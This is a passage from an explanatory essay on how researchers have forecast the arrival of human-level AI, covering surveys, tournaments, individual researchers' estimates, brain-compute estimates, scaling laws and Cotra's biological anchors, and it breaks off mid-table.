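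The people who said twenty years were wrong. Those who said fifty years expected human-level machines in 2022, and we don't yet know how far off they were. If HLMI arrives in 2042, they were twenty years too early. If the fifth of Cybernews respondents who think that AGI already exists are right, the fifty-year forecast was almost exactly right. The fifty-year answers may also have been imprecise. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* points out that there seem to have been only five possible answers, so someone who thought 35 years might have rounded up. Even so, the median forecast of fifty years was longer than the median in almost all later surveys.

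The results of Michie's poll don't fit the common story that early AI researchers were wildly optimistic. However, in Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) finds some evidence of widespread over-optimism in the field's first years. One possible reason is that some pioneers underestimated how long it would take to understand the mind, which made their dates for AI too early as well. Some thought that working out how humans think was a minor problem that would take a matter of years. Others believed that a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour and that they could discover them by studying chess. The contrast with Michie's poll may also arise because people who volunteer predictions in public are probably bolder than people who answer a poll.

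*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of such public predictions. It used a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the middle of any range, or the year by which the predictor gave AI a 50% chance where there was one. Predictions fifty years apart were common. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away. They also tested a popular joke that researchers predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. The joke seems to be unfair, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

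Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column recording how each prediction was made, in which one possible entry was "expert authority". As a result, Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and several others counted as experts in some rows and non-experts in others. Both authors accepted the correction, and Armstrong produced a new breakdown.

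| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look quite different, though each contains few predictions. Armstrong still saw a preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except the last. We can learn little about AI from a forecast that stays about twenty years away however much time passes.

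The 2012 paper also compares current predictions with 15 that had already failed, and finds the two sets alike. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the failed predictions were bound to be short-range ones that put AI too early. A 1972 prediction that AI was sixty years away could not have failed by 2012, because its date had not arrived and strong AI did not yet exist to show that the prediction was too late.

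### The 2022 tournament

Forecasts of exam scores and prices can be checked much sooner. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for a tournament on risks to humanity. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compares them with the forecasts.

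The questions covered the future scores of AI models on three standard tests and when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to the actual outcomes.

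| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

One such surprise proves little, because an event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. The four results together were closer to one big surprise than to four, because language models got better at nearly everything in those years. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 500 by the experts' probabilities and about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'.

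The participants overestimated progress on hydrogen and carbon capture, so they did not underrate technology in general. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate and did much better than members of the public.

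Neither individual participants nor the group's median forecast beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The institute points out that the questions favored such rules, because many concerned slow changes or rare events that did not occur. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that expert intuition is more reliable than extending a trend.

### Newer results from the standing panel

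The institute's current panel has made the same kind of error. In late 2025 it forecast how well the best AI model would do on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

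A reader's comment under that post makes the jump look smaller. The set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best models before it had solved only one each, but three different problems between them. The best single score therefore rose from 7% to 33%, but the share of problems solved by at least one model rose only from 20% to 33%.

AI researchers have also moved forecasts to later dates. Respondents in later surveys did so for 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2016. Perhaps they had found the tasks harder than expected, or many people will always say that an unsolved task is a few years away.

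In another question, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI up to the end of 2030 and asked how the panel would vote at that date on which description best matched actual progress. Even in the slow version, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Critics objected that the question had no option for less progress than this, and that calling it "slow" would push respondents towards high expectations. One of the researchers behind the panel replied that "best matching" also covers anything slower, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true.

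The critics also objected to how the institute reported the answers. It announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress, when the panellists had in fact estimated what share of the panel would choose each description. An expert who was certain that 23% would choose rapid, 28% slow and 49% moderate would answer 23% for rapid progress, even though she thought it had no chance of winning the vote. The institute accepted this in December 2025 and corrected its report, which now gives 23% as the share of the panel that the average expert expects to choose rapid progress. The mistake does not affect the panel's dates for AGI, because the institute did ask how likely agreement was on those.

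### From benchmarks to strong AI

Forecasters have recently underestimated how quickly AI test scores would rise. Whether this error suggests that their dates for strong AI are also too late depends on how they arrived at those dates.

In 2022, two hypothetical forecasters, Ruth and Daniel, both expected Olympiad gold in 2035 and strong AI in 2080. Ruth expected steady progress, with Olympiad mathematics about a quarter of the way to strong AI. Progress has been much faster than she expected, so she should bring 2080 forward, perhaps by decades. Daniel chose 2080 because he thinks machines will struggle with unfamiliar situations and with jobs that nobody can set as an exam. He was just as wrong about the Olympiad, but the medal is little evidence about those obstacles. He should trust his own judgement somewhat less and therefore widen his range of dates in both directions.

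Armstrong and Sotala make a related distinction between grind and insight. People can predict fairly well how long grind will take, because it only needs more work and money. Hardly any mathematician will predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture, because the proof needs an idea that nobody has had. The missed benchmarks suggest that strong AI will come sooner than most surveys estimate if it only needs more of what companies are already doing, but they are much weaker evidence about the date if it needs a new idea.

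The tournament's results so far don't help in deciding whose long-range views to trust. The institute compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100 and found no correlation. This result applies only loosely to forecasts of when strong AI will arrive, because the participants were estimating risks rather than dates. The next batch of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

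## Which researchers have put strong AI many decades away, and why?

Survey respondents give dates but seldom explain them. Scott Aaronson, Robin Hanson, Rodney Brooks and a few other researchers have publicly explained why they expected a long wait, and some later described what they had got wrong. Some of their reasons are arguments based on claims that other people can check. Others are impressions of how hard the problem is, formed over years of work in the field, which may be sound but which nobody else can examine.

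### Aaronson's "centuries or millennia"

In 2008 Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, published an essay called *The Singularity Is Far* after reading a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil expected that by about 2045 advances in AI, neuroscience and other fields would let people upload their brains to computers and live for ever. Aaronson thought this was compatible with the laws of physics, but he was not convinced it would happen by 2045, or even by 2300. He wrote that, if forced to guess, he would call human-level AI "a slog of many more centuries or millennia". When a reader objected that hardly any human goal had ever taken that long, he added that "black swans", or surprises, could change the whole problem.

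He gave five reasons for not spending his life on the subject. The most important, he said, was that researchers could not yet answer much easier questions that they would probably have to answer first. He compared AI with P versus NP, the open problem of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Theorists can state that problem exactly but have no idea how to solve it, so they learn to work on easier problems and to hedge when asked how long the original will take. He wrote that even the greatest mathematicians could say almost nothing useful about how far away a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was.

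This is a good argument for working on something else, but it doesn't support any date, even one centuries away, because its premise is that nobody can tell how far away strong AI is. Aaronson gives his guess under another of his reasons, his "limited" experience of AI research. He had tried to write a chatbot at twelve, programmed football-playing robots at Cornell and studied machine learning at Berkeley, and he came away with the impression that the field was making exciting progress and had a very long way to go.

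Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, replied in the comments that Aaronson was confusing his ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was far off. He wrote that we can be fairly sure there is no clever shortcut to building a star from hydrogen because we know what it takes, but nobody knows what it takes to build an AI. He added that a problem feels hard to anyone who cannot solve it, however close the solution is. According to Yudkowsky, heavier-than-air flight and atomic energy looked fifty years away or impossible a century before they were achieved, and still did five years before.

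Aaronson answered that he had offered only a probabilistic guess. He also doubted Yudkowsky's historical examples. He said physicists in the 1930s had understood fairly quickly that an atomic bomb was possible, but that building one would mean turning a whole country into a uranium-enrichment factory. He did not know what scientists had thought about flight in 1898. Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on these examples, and it counts equally against confident predictions that AI will arrive soon. Yudkowsky wrote that people were poor at predicting the timing of AI "one way or the other".

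Aaronson suspected that most of their disagreement came from Yudkowsky's talk of AI's "key". He thought AI was more like cancer or climate change, with a million little keys that open doors to more little keys. If he was right, a sudden arrival was very unlikely, but neither man had any way of knowing how many problems had to be solved.

### How Aaronson changed his mind

In a 2009 podcast with Yudkowsky, Aaronson said that his uncertainty about the date was "in the exponent", and that for all he knew the wait could be thousands of years. People later ridiculed him for this, but uncertainty of that kind leaves a lot of room for early dates. Suppose he had thought the wait was equally likely to be 1 to 10 years, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 or 1,000 to 10,000, and had spread his probability evenly over the exponent within each range. The chance of human-level AI within t years would then be

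P(t) = log₁₀(t) / 4.

That gives a 25% chance of strong AI within ten years, about 31% by 2026 and 50% within a hundred years. Someone with these beliefs could truthfully say "perhaps thousands of years" and still have good reason to prepare for AI within a decade.

Aaronson later drew much the same lesson. *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022) quotes a comment in which he admits that he "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution", the rapid progress that came from training large neural networks. He had thought it stupid to expect human-level AI once computers were fast enough, because researchers would still need centuries or millennia to work out how to use the speed. By 2022 he thought there was more truth in the idea than almost anyone had imagined in 2000, though new designs had also mattered and nobody knew whether it would remain true up to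 AGI.

In *On being wrong about AI* (2023), Aaronson partly defended his younger self. He argued that hardly any experts had foreseen what happened, and that Yudkowsky had expected a revolutionary discovery, not the scaling up of neural networks. Once Aaronson saw the evidence, he took a temporary post at OpenAI to work on AI safety. He wrote that his mistake was to demand proof only from people who predicted dramatic change, and so to treat ignorance as a reason to expect little change. He gave no new date. Some of his colleagues expected language models to stop improving when training text ran out, and he did not know whether they were right.

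Some readers who commented had made similar misjudgements. Misha Belkin, a machine learning theorist, wrote that in 2010 he and his colleagues thought they understood learning reasonably well. Their theory implied that such progress was impossible with any existing method, and he thought new methods might take a hundred or a thousand years. Unlike Aaronson, who had relied mainly on an impression, Belkin had an argument and could identify why it was wrong. He and his colleagues had overestimated both their theory and the complexity of human intelligence. Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, found some of Kurzweil's forecasts wildly optimistic and poorly supported, but admitted that Kurzweil's record was better than his own.

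The same surprise can also make strong AI seem further away. After GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, the blogger who quoted Aaronson's 2022 comment decided that "the space of possible minds" was even larger than he had thought. He imagined AI as a string of 10,000 Christmas lights that works only when every bulb is good. If researchers have replaced 2,137 bad bulbs, including a hundred for GPT-3, nobody knows whether a few hundred bad ones remain or several thousand, and he asked why so many people assumed a few hundred. When AI was symbolic, built from rules that researchers wrote out, he had thought he was within twenty years of a program that could read Shakespeare in an interesting way. The collapse of AI funding in the mid-1980s ended that hope, and he thinks living through it made him more cautious than reading about it would have.

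### Kruel's interviews, 2011–12

Alexander Kruel, who was neither a journalist nor an academic, began emailing AI researchers in 2011 with questions about the dangers of AI. He asked by what years they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of roughly human-level machine intelligence, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress. He also asked how quickly such a machine might improve itself and whether it could cause human extinction. Several people objected to the phrase "human-level", and later versions asked about AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming.

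| Respondent | What the dates refer to | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J. Storrs Hall | AI as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2020 | 2030 | 2040 |
| Pei Wang | The same | 2020 | 2030 | 2050 |
| Nils Nilsson | AI that can do about 80% of human jobs | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
| Brandon Rohrer | Human-level machine intelligence | 2032 | 2052 | 2072 |
| Tim Finin | The same | in 20 years | in 100 years | in 200 years |

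Counting from 2012, Finin's 50% year is 2112, the only one in the table that is still fifty to a hundred years away. Neither he nor the other four explained their dates, and Rohrer called his own wild guesses. But Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, did make the question more precise by asking what share of people's jobs AI could do, instead of whether it had human-level intelligence.

Most of the reasoning came from people who refused to name a year. Alan Bundy wanted to start with the assumptions behind the questions rather than answer them directly. Pat Hayes rejected the idea that intelligence has levels, like the sea, because machines were already superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others. He did say "never" about an accurate copy of a human being or a human personality, which he considered probably close to impossible and of no practical use. But a machine that does all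 human intellectual work need not be such a copy, so his answer does not show that he thought strong AI impossible.

Peter Bentley argued that an artificial brain could resemble ours only if it went through a similar evolutionary history. He allowed that a machine without that history might be clever in other ways, so his argument, too, is limited to brains like ours. Paul Cohen concluded from sixty years of AI research that "generality is hard, specialization is easy". He expected people to spend another few decades building assistants for scientists, and thought human-level general reasoning was still well beyond reach. Cohen's claim is about what machines could not yet do, so later results can count for or against it.

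One researcher who asked for anonymity said the field was at an impasse and needed a breakthrough from someone comparable to Newton or Einstein. Aaronson dates the rapid improvement of neural networks from roughly 2012, almost immediately after that remark. The researcher may still be right that truly human-like intelligence needs a great new idea, but AI could progress much further without one than the word "impasse" suggested.

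The reasons people gave in these interviews are useful, but the interviews are not a reliable poll. Kruel chose whom to write to, and many of those who replied declined to answer, often because they thought the questions were unanswerable.

### Hanson's way of measuring the distance

Robin Hanson, an economist who spent nine years in AI research from the mid-1980s, tried to replace guesses about the future with judgements about the past. Hanson (2012), in *AI Progress Estimate*, describes going back to a conference on probability in AI and asking people with twenty years in the field how far it had come in that time towards human-level ability. They roughly agreed with his own answer, 5 to 10%, and had noticed no acceleration. From there he used the same steady-pace projection as Grace and colleagues in their 2023 survey. For a field that has covered a fraction f of the distance in 20 years,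 it is

years remaining = 20 × (1 − f) / f.

This gives 380 years for 5% and 180 years for 10%. Hanson's own estimate was looser, at least a century and perhaps many centuries. He kept asking specialists he met about their own fields until 2017. The last column below applies the formula to some of their answers.

| Specialist | Field | Progress in 20 years | Years remaining at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
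| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | 80 |
| Boi Faltings, 2013 | Constraint satisfaction | Already above human level | 0 |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Less than 1% | More than 1,980 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | 180 |
| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Explanations people can understand | Less than 0.5% | More than 3,980 |

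The method makes every step visible, but the percentages are still impressions, because nobody has measured the distance from a 1992 robot hand to a human one. Kautz and Dollar had also noticed progress accelerating in their fields, so assuming a steady pace there may be wrong.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* tests the method on a larger group. The median answer in Hanson's informal sample of about fifteen people implied that human-level AI would take 372 years from 2020. Answers to a similar question in AI Impacts' 2016 survey implied only 36. How long respondents had worked in their field explains part of the gap.

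| Time in the field (2016 survey) | People | Median years remaining from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 |

Acceleration alone can produce this pattern, so the veterans' estimates aren't necessarily the most reliable. Suppose a field covered 5% of the distance between 1996 and 2006 and another 15% between 2006 and 2016. Someone who joined in 1996 has seen 20% in twenty years and would conclude that the remaining 80% will take 80 years. Someone who joined in 2006 has seen 15% in ten years and would conclude that it will take 53. Both remember the past correctly, but if the pace keeps tripling every decade, the field will finish in about 13 years.

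Two-thirds of the 2016 respondents said that progress in their field was speeding up. The newcomers may also have overrated advances they had seen first-hand, and eight veterans are too few to settle the matter. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* suggests that Hanson's estimates may also be long because he met people from slow fields, or because people tended to agree with him in conversation. It also considers that his method may be better, since people asked directly when a project will finish tend to be far too optimistic, and looking at past progress helps correct this.

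At Cardie's rate of 1% a year, natural language processing would have gone from 20% of the way in 2013 to about 33% in 2026. Few people who use a current language model would put it that low. Robot hands have improved much less, so the method may have failed only in some fields.

In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson writes that AGI will probably not arrive before 2150. He recalls leaving graduate school for Silicon Valley in 1983 because new demonstrations had wrongly convinced him that human-level AI was close. Similar demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950, he writes, and people are bad at judging how far the field has to go. The repeated false alarms are evidence against getting excited over any one demonstration, but if people judge this badly, that is also a reason to doubt his own estimate.

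In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says he distrusts researchers' fifty-year forecasts partly because answers in the surveys changed with the wording of the question. The same objection applies to his own method, since asking how far a field has come is another way of wording the question, and it produced much longer timelines in his sample.

### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who entered the field as a graduate student in 1976, published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel on 1 January 2018 and promised to score them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. His label "not in my lifetime" means not before 2050, when he will be 95.

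Brooks does not predict when strong AI will arrive, but he gives earliest dates for three particular abilities. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he still expects an AI with a continuous existence at the level of a mouse no earlier than 2030, and a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog no earlier than 2048. He does not expect a robot to understand its own existence, or to understand people as a six-year-old does, before 2050. If strong AI needs a six-year-old's understanding of people, his prediction implies that it will arrive after 2050, though he doesn't say how long after. However, a program might be able to do every desk job without a dog's abilities.

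In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judges that his forecasts held up well and were, if anything, "a little too optimistic". He had predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023 and that someone had already written the key paper. Language models fit that description, though he admits he had no idea it would be them.

Two features of the scorecard make Brooks's record look better than it is. First, a "no earlier than" prediction is counted as correct whether the event comes one year after the date or a thousand. In mid-2026 he scored seven predictions early. Six set only an earliest date, and he counted them as correct. The seventh was that there would be regular suborbital tourist flights by 2026, and he concedes that he was too optimistic. Second, Brooks decides for himself what counts. For example, he does not regard Waymo's taxis as truly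 driverless, because remote staff can give the cars instructions. He explains such decisions openly, and he relaxed his definition in the companies' favour when counting cities with driverless taxis.

His reasons are strongest where he has built the machines himself. A company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into people's homes, and he says that nobody has yet shown a robot that can find its way around almost any real home, with its stairs and clutter. He writes that the humanoid robots in company videos move through film sets with wide, clear paths and no people around. Anyone can check that claim against the next demonstration. His date for the dog is closer to an impression. Hiltzik (2026), in *A leading technologist deflates hype over robots*, quotes him as saying that such a robot is "so much harder than most people imagine", but that may be true whether the robot is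 twenty years away or two hundred.

### Estimates that moved in both directions

The best-known researchers to shorten their estimates are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. In May 2023 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. One of his reasons was that language models hold far more knowledge than any person with far fewer connections than a brain, so they may have a better way of learning. Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that July that systems such as ChatGPT had surprised him, and that human-level AI, which had seemed decades or even centuries away, might arrive within a few years or decades.

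Bengio's surprise is good evidence that his old estimate was too confident, but little evidence of how much he should change it. Hinton offered an argument, but critics can reply that language models also read vastly more text than any person could, so they may learn less from each sentence than a child does.

Many forecasters lengthened their timelines for strong AI in 2025. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* traces part of the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Developers trained them on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and many people in the industry hoped the skills would carry over to messier work, but enthusiasm faded during the year. By the time Rob Wiblin published his explanation, opinion was already swinging back toward shorter timelines. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines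 in 2026?* lists later developments, including AI models that could complete software tasks that take a professional a full day. This is impressive progress on checkable work, but it doesn't settle the 2025 doubts about whether the skills would carry over to other work.

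## Does faster hardware settle when strong AI will arrive?

Some forecasters have tried to use the price of computers to predict when strong AI will arrive. They estimate how many calculations a human brain does per second, then extend the trend in how much computing a dollar buys to find the year when a machine as fast as a brain becomes affordable. They expect strong AI at about that time or soon after.

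Computers passed most estimates of the brain's speed years ago without becoming strong AI, so the simple argument that strong AI will arrive once hardware matches the brain has failed. A more careful version also includes the computation used for training. Its predicted dates span many decades and depend heavily on guesses about how much training strong AI needs.

### A brain for a thousand dollars

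The roboticist Hans Moravec made a forecast of this kind in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He started with the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, because scientists understood its computations better than those of the rest of the brain. He scaled up from there to estimate that the whole brain performs about 10¹³ (ten trillion) operations a second. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) retells the forecast as an imaginary conversation with Moravec. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and strong AI to arrive with them. Supercomputers reached it several years early, but strong AI did not arrive.

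The best-known version is Ray Kurzweil's. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, multiplied the number of neurons in the brain by the connections per neuron and the calculations per second in each connection:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶

Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 20 million billion calculations a second by around 2023. In *The Singularity*, an interview from about the same time as this forecast, he said the hardware would take "about twenty years". He allowed longer for the software and expected machine intelligence comparable to a human's within thirty years, by the early 2030s, so it is too early to judge that part of his forecast.

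Kurzweil argued that the date hardly depends on getting the brain right. If the estimate is too low by a factor k, the machine arrives late by

delay = doubling time × log₂(k).

When computing power per dollar doubles every year, an error of a hundredfold costs less than seven years. But this works only if the doubling time stays short, and Kurzweil expected it to get even shorter. He fitted this curve to 49 machines from the twentieth century and extended it:

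log₁₀(calculations per second for $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

For 2023 it gives about 10¹⁶, and it passes 2 × 10¹⁶ the year after. By then the curve doubles every eleven months.

Computing prices have not fallen as fast as Kurzweil forecast. In 2024 Nvidia's chief executive said that its new Blackwell AI chips would cost $30,000 to $40,000 each. A Blackwell chip does roughly 2.2 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, a usual format for training AI. At $35,000 a chip, $1,000 buys about 6 × 10¹³ calculations a second, roughly 1/300 of what Kurzweil forecast for 2023. Matching his figure for the brain would take nine chips, costing about $315,000. The chips are roughly four times as fast with 4-bit numbers, which are less precise but may be good enough for imitating a brain. Even at that speed, his forecast was about 80 times too high.

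A factor of 300 is a little more than eight doublings, so if prices halve only every two and a half years, the thousand-dollar brain will arrive about twenty years after 2024. Kurzweil's forecast for supercomputers was much closer. He expected them to match the brain by 2010, and China's Tianhe-2 passed 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2013.

The supercomputer date matters more for strong AI, because the first laboratory to build it won't be limited to $1,000 of hardware. Large companies have easily been able to pay $315,000 for hardware as fast as a brain for years.

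### How fast is a brain?

Moravec's and Kurzweil's figures differ by a factor of 2,000, and the true number could lie outside that range. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than thirty experts and compared four ways of estimating the number. He measured speed in floating point operations per second (FLOP/s). Each operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers in a computer's version of scientific notation.

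Carlsmith relies most on a method that adds up the work of the brain's parts. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections, and each carries a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second on average. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce each signal's effect, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Kurzweil's figure is near the top of this range because he assumed that every connection works 200 times a second. Yudkowsky points out that this is about the fastest a typical neuron can fire, and that most neurons fire far more slowly most of the time.

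Carlsmith gives less weight to Moravec's method, which scales up from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate. The retina may be unlike the rest of the brain, and nobody is sure what the visual cortex, the other obvious candidate, is doing.

Physics offers a way to set an upper limit. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature, and the brain runs on about 20 watts. It can therefore erase at most

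20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹

bits a second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain cannot do more operations than that. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument airtight, but several of his experts were confident in it. His fourth method, based on how much information the brain moves around, he only sketches.

Joe Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to do tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that a computer needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. He is a philosopher by training and asks readers not to put too much weight on the numbers. Neuroscientists have no agreed figure, and he thinks the experts who talked to him may have favoured low ones. He also estimated how much computing power would be enough, which may be far more than is necessary. For example, a pocket calculator does long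 division with a tiny fraction of the operations that a brain uses.

Half of one Blackwell chip is as fast as a brain, by Carlsmith's central estimate. Even in 2020, a $10,000 chip did about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, did about 4 × 10¹⁷, more than the top of his preferred range. But a computer also needs enough memory to simulate a brain. Eugene Izhikevich didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of the connections in his simulation, so the computer had to recompute the brain's anatomy at every step.

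### Where the software comes from

The usual objection to Kurzweil is that a fast computer is useless without software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) gives, as the first step in Paul Allen's case against him, the claim that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. Kurzweil agreed, calling hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and saying that without the software "you just have an extremely fast calculator". He expected scientists to get the software mainly by copying the brain's design.

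AI companies have obtained much of their software by training neural networks. A program runs the network over and over, adjusting millions or billions of numbers in it until its answers improve. Training therefore takes much more computation than using the trained network once. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. He points out that training turns computation and data into software that people would not otherwise know how to make. The difficulty of making the software then depends at least partly on how much hardware and data someone can obtain.

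Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machines that learn by trial and error, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that simple methods which make good use of more computation had repeatedly beaten methods built on researchers' own knowledge. In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching through enormous numbers of positions, which disappointed researchers who had tried to teach machines how people think about chess. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The lesson is bitter because the researchers' knowledge usually helps at first, before methods that use more computation overtake it.

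Scaling laws give the idea some numbers. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's error in predicting the next piece of text falls smoothly as training computation C grows, roughly as

error ∝ C^(−0.05).

Ten times as much computation reduces the error by about 11 percent, and a hundred times as much reduces it by about 21 percent. The improvement is small but regular, and companies have used such curves to decide how large a model to train.

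These curves make it harder to dismiss hardware, but they don't give a date for strong AI. They predict how well a model guesses text, and nobody knows how low the error must go before the model can do a lawyer's job, or whether any level would be low enough. Researchers can use Sutton's lesson to choose a kind of method, but not to work out how much computation it will need. People also had to invent methods that could use the extra computation, such as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind most current language models.

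### A lifetime of learning

If training is where the software comes from, perhaps the machine has to match everything a brain computes while growing up. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s a person reaches the age of thirty after

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. If a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, that is as many as twenty brains perform from birth to age thirty. The group estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or as many as five hundred brains perform over the same period, to train Grok 4, released in 2025. Neither model could do the whole range of human intellectual work.

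The comparison depends on the estimate of the brain's speed.

| Speed of the brain (FLOP/s) | Operations in 30 years | GPT-4's training | Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 2,000 lifetimes | 50,000 lifetimes |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 20 lifetimes | 500 lifetimes |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | One fifth of a lifetime | 5 lifetimes |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 1/50,000 of a lifetime | 1/2,000 of a lifetime |

Grok 4 used more computation than a human brain does in thirty years, even at the top of Carlsmith's preferred range for the brain's speed. So matching a lifetime's computation was not enough by itself to produce strong AI, unless the brain is much faster than most of his evidence suggests.

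One possible reason is that the calculation leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain a baby starts with. Current training methods may also waste much of the computation they use. And the models used their computation to process far more text than anyone could read, so they can supply many more facts than any adult but have gaps that no adult has. The failed comparison doesn't show which of these reasons matters most.

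### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), tried to repair the hardware argument in a long draft report. Announcing it in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that its numbers were "very much in flux", but it became one of the most influential forecasts in AI safety.

Cotra forecast transformative AI, which she defined as AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The blogger Scott Alexander comments in *Biological Anchors* (2022) that such a system would probably have to be about as smart as a human. Cotra asked how much computation a company would need to train it with 2020 methods, and when a company could afford that much. Since nobody knew how much it would take, she gave six possible answers, each tied to a fact about biology, and weighted them by how plausible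 she found them. A 2022 summary by Epoch AI lists the medians and weights.

| Anchor | Training takes about as much computation as | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain uses from birth to age 32, with adjustments | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network needs if feedback takes seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network needs if it has as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
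| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network needs if feedback takes hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
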